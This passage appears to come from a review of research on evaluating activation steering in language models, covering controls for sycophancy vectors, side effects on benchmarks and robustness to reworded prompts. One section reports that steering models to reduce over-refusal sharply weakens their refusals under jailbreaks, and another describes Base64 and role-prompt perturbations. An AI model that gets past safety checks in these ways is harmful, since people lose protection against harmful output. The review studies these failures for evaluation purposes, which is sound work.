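| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had decided in advance to require a p-value below 0.01 after correcting for the three comparisons. By that standard, the CAA vector beat the random and subspace controls but narrowly failed to beat the scrambled ones. The p-value for the scrambled controls is (1 + 4)/(1 + 320), or 0.016. It would have been 0.009 if two of them, rather than four, had been above 4.23.

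The random vectors raised the margin by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the CAA vector's effect. Without these controls, a researcher would have attributed that quarter to the concept. General disturbance can't explain the rest, because reversing the CAA vector lowered the margin by 3.90.

The full test also covered the questions on which steering did worst. It required the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes to be higher than the controls' seventh-lowest changes. The CAA vector's seventh-lowest change was −1.50, so at least seven questions moved well in the wrong direction, and the vector failed this part against all three kinds of control. Luo and colleagues hadn't established how often a good vector would pass this part, so they don't treat the failure as evidence that the vector had no specific effect.

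### Why scrambled vectors can steer so well

The four scrambled vectors that beat the CAA vector had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Across all 320 scrambled vectors, the rank correlation between this similarity and the effect on the margin was 0.94.

Scrambling can fail to remove the original direction. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every training pair gives exactly the same difference, d. Any scrambled average is then a multiple of d. After the researcher adjusts its strength to match the off-target KL, that average is either the steering vector or its reverse. About half the controls would then have exactly the same effect as the steering vector, so the steering vector could never pass the test, however specific it was.

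Real differences vary, but the problem remains. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the scrambled vectors' cosines is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. If every difference has length 5 and extends 3 units along the steering vector, A is 0.6. The value for this experiment was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Using more pairs doesn't help, because scrambling shrinks the part along the steering vector and the rest of the average at the same rate. Over 21 combinations of layer and dataset in two related Qwen models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

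The test still limits false positives as intended, provided that swapping the labels within a pair would make no difference if there were no real effect. But it becomes harder to pass as the training pairs agree more closely, and close agreement is desirable when building a steering vector. A pass is therefore informative, but a failure may only mean that the controls shared much of the steering vector's direction. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the controls' cosines, which take one line of linear algebra to compute, alongside the p-value.

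In a later experiment, they scrambled the labels so that each block of 16 pairs had eight positive and eight negative signs, which cancels whatever all the pairs have in common. Vectors that made the model continue English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxicity passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. However, none of these three results held up under a check that allowed the labels to be slightly less interchangeable than the test assumes.

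The 960 controls also reveal how closely a vector has to match the original to have a similar effect:

| Average cosine with CAA vector | Average change in margin |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 |
| −0.49 | −0.70 |
| 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 0.30 | 3.07 |
| 0.49 | 3.60 |
| 0.90 | 4.13 |
| 1 (the CAA vector) | 4.23 |

A cosine of 0.30 was enough to produce 73% of the full effect. The direction clearly matters, but the results don't show that the CAA vector is the only direction for sycophancy. Luo and colleagues also built vectors that were random except for a chosen alignment with the gradient of the behaviour score. When these had the same cosine with the gradient as the CAA vector, 0.15, they raised the margin by 3.94. Apparently, almost any vector with that cosine would have worked nearly as well as the CAA vector. These results all come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

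### New data and users who are right

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, using 512 examples to build vectors and 1,024 to test them. In Qwen3-14B, steering raised the margin by 0.37, and reversing the vector lowered it by 0.90. Steering didn't reproduce the gain in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and it lowered the margin by 0.13 in Gemma-3-27B. Accuracy didn't clearly improve in any of the three models.

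In another of their experiments, on learned directions in Qwen2.5, larger margins also changed few answers. The score shift grew from about 4 to 12 as the dose rose, but only one direction flipped 10% of the answers, at a KL of 65, about 650 times the dose in the main experiment.

They also tested whether the anti-sycophancy vectors made models more accurate or only more likely to disagree with the user. For each of 64 science facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They scored Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by the likelihood of complete answer choices and, separately, of continuations. For both models and both scoring methods, steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong. In three of these four cases, it lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model oppose the user. The exception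 was Qwen3-14B scored on answer choices, where the correct answer's score rose in both situations, but accuracy when the user was wrong still fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

Steering looked more successful in Qwen when judged by likelihoods, but more successful in DeepSeek when three people rated the models' written replies. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of replies that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek, but by only 1.6 in Qwen. When the user was right, the share rose by 3 points in DeepSeek and didn't change in Qwen. The test covered only 64 facts, and nearly all the replies reached the 64-token limit, so the results don't show how steering would affect longer answers.

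### Controls in four smaller models

Raj ran similar controls on a wider range of behaviours, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each of 109 combinations of behaviour, layer and dose, Raj compared the CAA vector with 20 control vectors of each kind. CAA raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average:

| Control | Average gain from controls | Settings where CAA beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
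|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Random, equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |
| Scrambled labels | 0.001 | 72% |

This is good evidence that the CAA vectors did more than disturb the models, and it covers seven behaviours instead of one. But the near-zero averages make the controls look weaker than they were. A scrambled vector is as likely to point against the CAA vector as along it, so large effects in opposite directions cancel. CAA beat the scrambled controls' 97.5th percentile in only 72% of settings, and in Llama 3.1 in only 53%. (With 20 vectors, that percentile lies between the two best controls, so Raj treats these shares as descriptive.)

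Averaging also removes any general drift towards the behaviour, because Raj counts a rise in the behaviour as a gain under positive steering and a loss under negative steering. If random vectors raised every score slightly, as they did in Luo and colleagues' experiment, their average gain here would still be close to zero.

### Damage outside the protected tests

A steering vector can outperform every control and still harm unrelated abilities. Raj therefore limited how much accuracy a model could lose on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense). Raj accepted a dose only if the 95% interval for the change in accuracy on each benchmark excluded a loss as large as the limit.

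With a limit of one percentage point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. Of the other 24 settings, only nine both kept their effect on behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings did both. Some failures under the one-point limit may be due to noise, since a harmless vector can easily have an interval that extends more than a point below zero.

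Raj then tested the settings chosen under the three-point limit on two benchmarks not used to choose them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, meaning the models predicted ordinary text less well, and the rise was generally larger at higher doses. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell by 10.2 percentage points on average. The fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings, but each setting was tested on just 64 problems, so one problem changed accuracy by 1.6 points.

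The three protected benchmarks score listed answers, but GSM8K requires the model to write out its reasoning, and one early mistake can make the final answer wrong. This may be why the limit didn't protect performance on GSM8K. If so, multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's abilities, just as they can miss changes in the target behaviour.

### Side effects across 23 methods

Yang and colleagues measured side effects more broadly in SteerScope, their October 2026 comparison of 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, in Gemma-2-2B and 9B. They used eleven scores covering relevance, fluency, knowledge, maths, language understanding, instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias and safety. They divided each change by the score's possible range and averaged the results, so a composite of 0.10 means the scores worsened by 10% of their range on average.

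Side effects generally grew as the steered models expressed the target concept more strongly. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, combines a learned direction with a gate that adjusts the steering strength for each token. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points out of 2 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

Some activation steering methods reached higher concept ratings than prompting could, but always with more side effects. This result doesn't depend much on how one weights the eleven scores. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them, no method beat prompting on both concept rating and side effects. When the weights fell mostly on a few scores, the figure was still 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger.

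Some loss of relevance is almost unavoidable in this test, because success means bringing an arbitrary concept into replies to ordinary requests. A recipe that mentions bridges is what the researcher wanted, but it is also a less relevant reply. Prompting reduces relevance too, so comparing the loss across methods is more informative than looking at its absolute size.

In Gemma-2-2B, weak steering with some vectors raised accuracy on MMLU, which was unrelated to the intended behaviour. Reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the side effects depended on the vector's direction as well as its size. Researchers have to measure unrelated behaviours directly because random controls wouldn't reveal these effects.

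### Behaviours close to the target

A steering vector can improve the target score by changing something other than the target behaviour. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, an ICML workshop poster, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the aggregate scores didn't show.

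Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer 50% of the time, an anti-stereotyped one 30% and an irrelevant one 20%. If steering changes these figures to 50%, 45% and 5%, the stereotyped share of the relevant answers falls from 63% to 53%. The model seems less biased, although it gives the stereotyped answer as often as before. Reporting all three figures would avoid this misreading.

Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) similarly attributes the spillover of steering between categories of behaviour to subspaces that the behaviours share.

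The most serious side effects may be in behaviours closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They included examples of the model refusing harmful requests when they built the vectors, so that steering would preserve those refusals. They then tested harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, a preface designed to get round the model's safeguards. These are the results for the mean difference:

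| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Testing only plain harmful requests would have shown little loss of safety in three of the four models. With jailbreaks, safety fell by 15 to 28 points. MMLU accuracy fell by at most three points in Qwen, Llama 3B and Gemma, so it would not have revealed the problem in those models. Another method removes an over-refusal direction after making it perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusal. It did somewhat better, but safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points.

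A steering vector meant to reduce over-refusal may instead make the model less likely to refuse any request. Suppose the logit for refusing exceeds the logit for complying by 5 on a plain harmful request, but by only 0.5 when the same request comes with a jailbreak. If steering lowers both differences by 1, the model will still refuse the plain request but will probably comply with the jailbroken one. Testing only plain harmful requests would therefore miss the general drop in refusal.

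Goyal and Daumé knew which related behaviour to check. *SteeringControl* (2025) makes such checks routine by steering one behaviour and measuring a fixed set of others. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) looks for side effects that nobody has listed in advance by comparing text from the original and altered models in matched contexts. It then tests the differences for statistical significance, correcting for the number examined.

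### Role prompts, rewording and encoding at a fixed dose

Steering also has to work on prompts unlike those the researcher used to tune it. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one steering strength for each model and method, then kept it fixed while they changed the prompts. They tested CAA, two methods based on principal components, and a probe direction they call ITI.

In one test, a role prompt told the model that an AI governance body was evaluating steering vectors. In another, the answer options had the labels 1 and 2 instead of A and B. Other prompts imposed a rule, such as always taking the side of humans, or translated the question into Chinese. The most drastic change encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of characters. With CAA steering towards refusal, the average probability of the refusing option was:

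| Model | Unsteered, original prompt | Steered, original prompt | Role | New labels | Rule | Chinese | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

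Ding and colleagues conclude that steering is brittle, especially under Base64. The scores fall to about 0.5, which is what guessing would give. But they report no unsteered scores for the changed prompts, so their results don't separate the effect of steering from that of the prompt. A model that can't decode Base64 would score about 0.5 with or without a steering vector. Similarly, the role prompt might have made Llama-2-13B more likely to refuse even without steering.

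The benchmark's rule for robustness has the same weakness. It divides each steered score on a changed prompt by the steered score on the original prompt, and the lowest ratio must be at least 0.80. Of the eight combinations of model and method that Ding and colleagues judged this way, only CAA in Gemma passed. Its score under Base64 was 0.48, below Llama-2-7B's 0.51, but it passed because its original score was only 0.58, which gave a ratio of 0.83. Llama's original score was 0.77, so its ratio was 0.66. Any vector with an original score of 0.62 or less would pass even if the model guessed at random on the changed prompts.

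The more reliable finding concerns the original prompts. None of the eight combinations met the benchmark's standard for controlling refusal, which requires a steered score of at least 0.70, a rise of at least 0.15, and a fairly consistent effect across questions. CAA in Llama-2-7B reached 0.77, but that was a rise of only 0.12. (Ding and colleagues also report a sharp fall under Base64 for hallucination in Llama-2-7B. However, they list identical scores for hallucination and corrigibility in that model, without steering and with all four methods, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

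All the outcomes in FaithSteer-BENCH are multiple-choice, including the checks on general ability, so it doesn't test whether steered free text holds up under the same changes. SteerScope has some evidence on translation. Yang and colleagues used vectors built from English examples to steer Gemma-2-2B's free-text replies to prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With mean-difference vectors, the concept rating rose by 0.31 points out of 2 both in English and, on average, in the other four languages, so a check that measured only the concept would have found that steering transferred almost perfectly. But relevance fell by 0.61 points in the other languages, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26.
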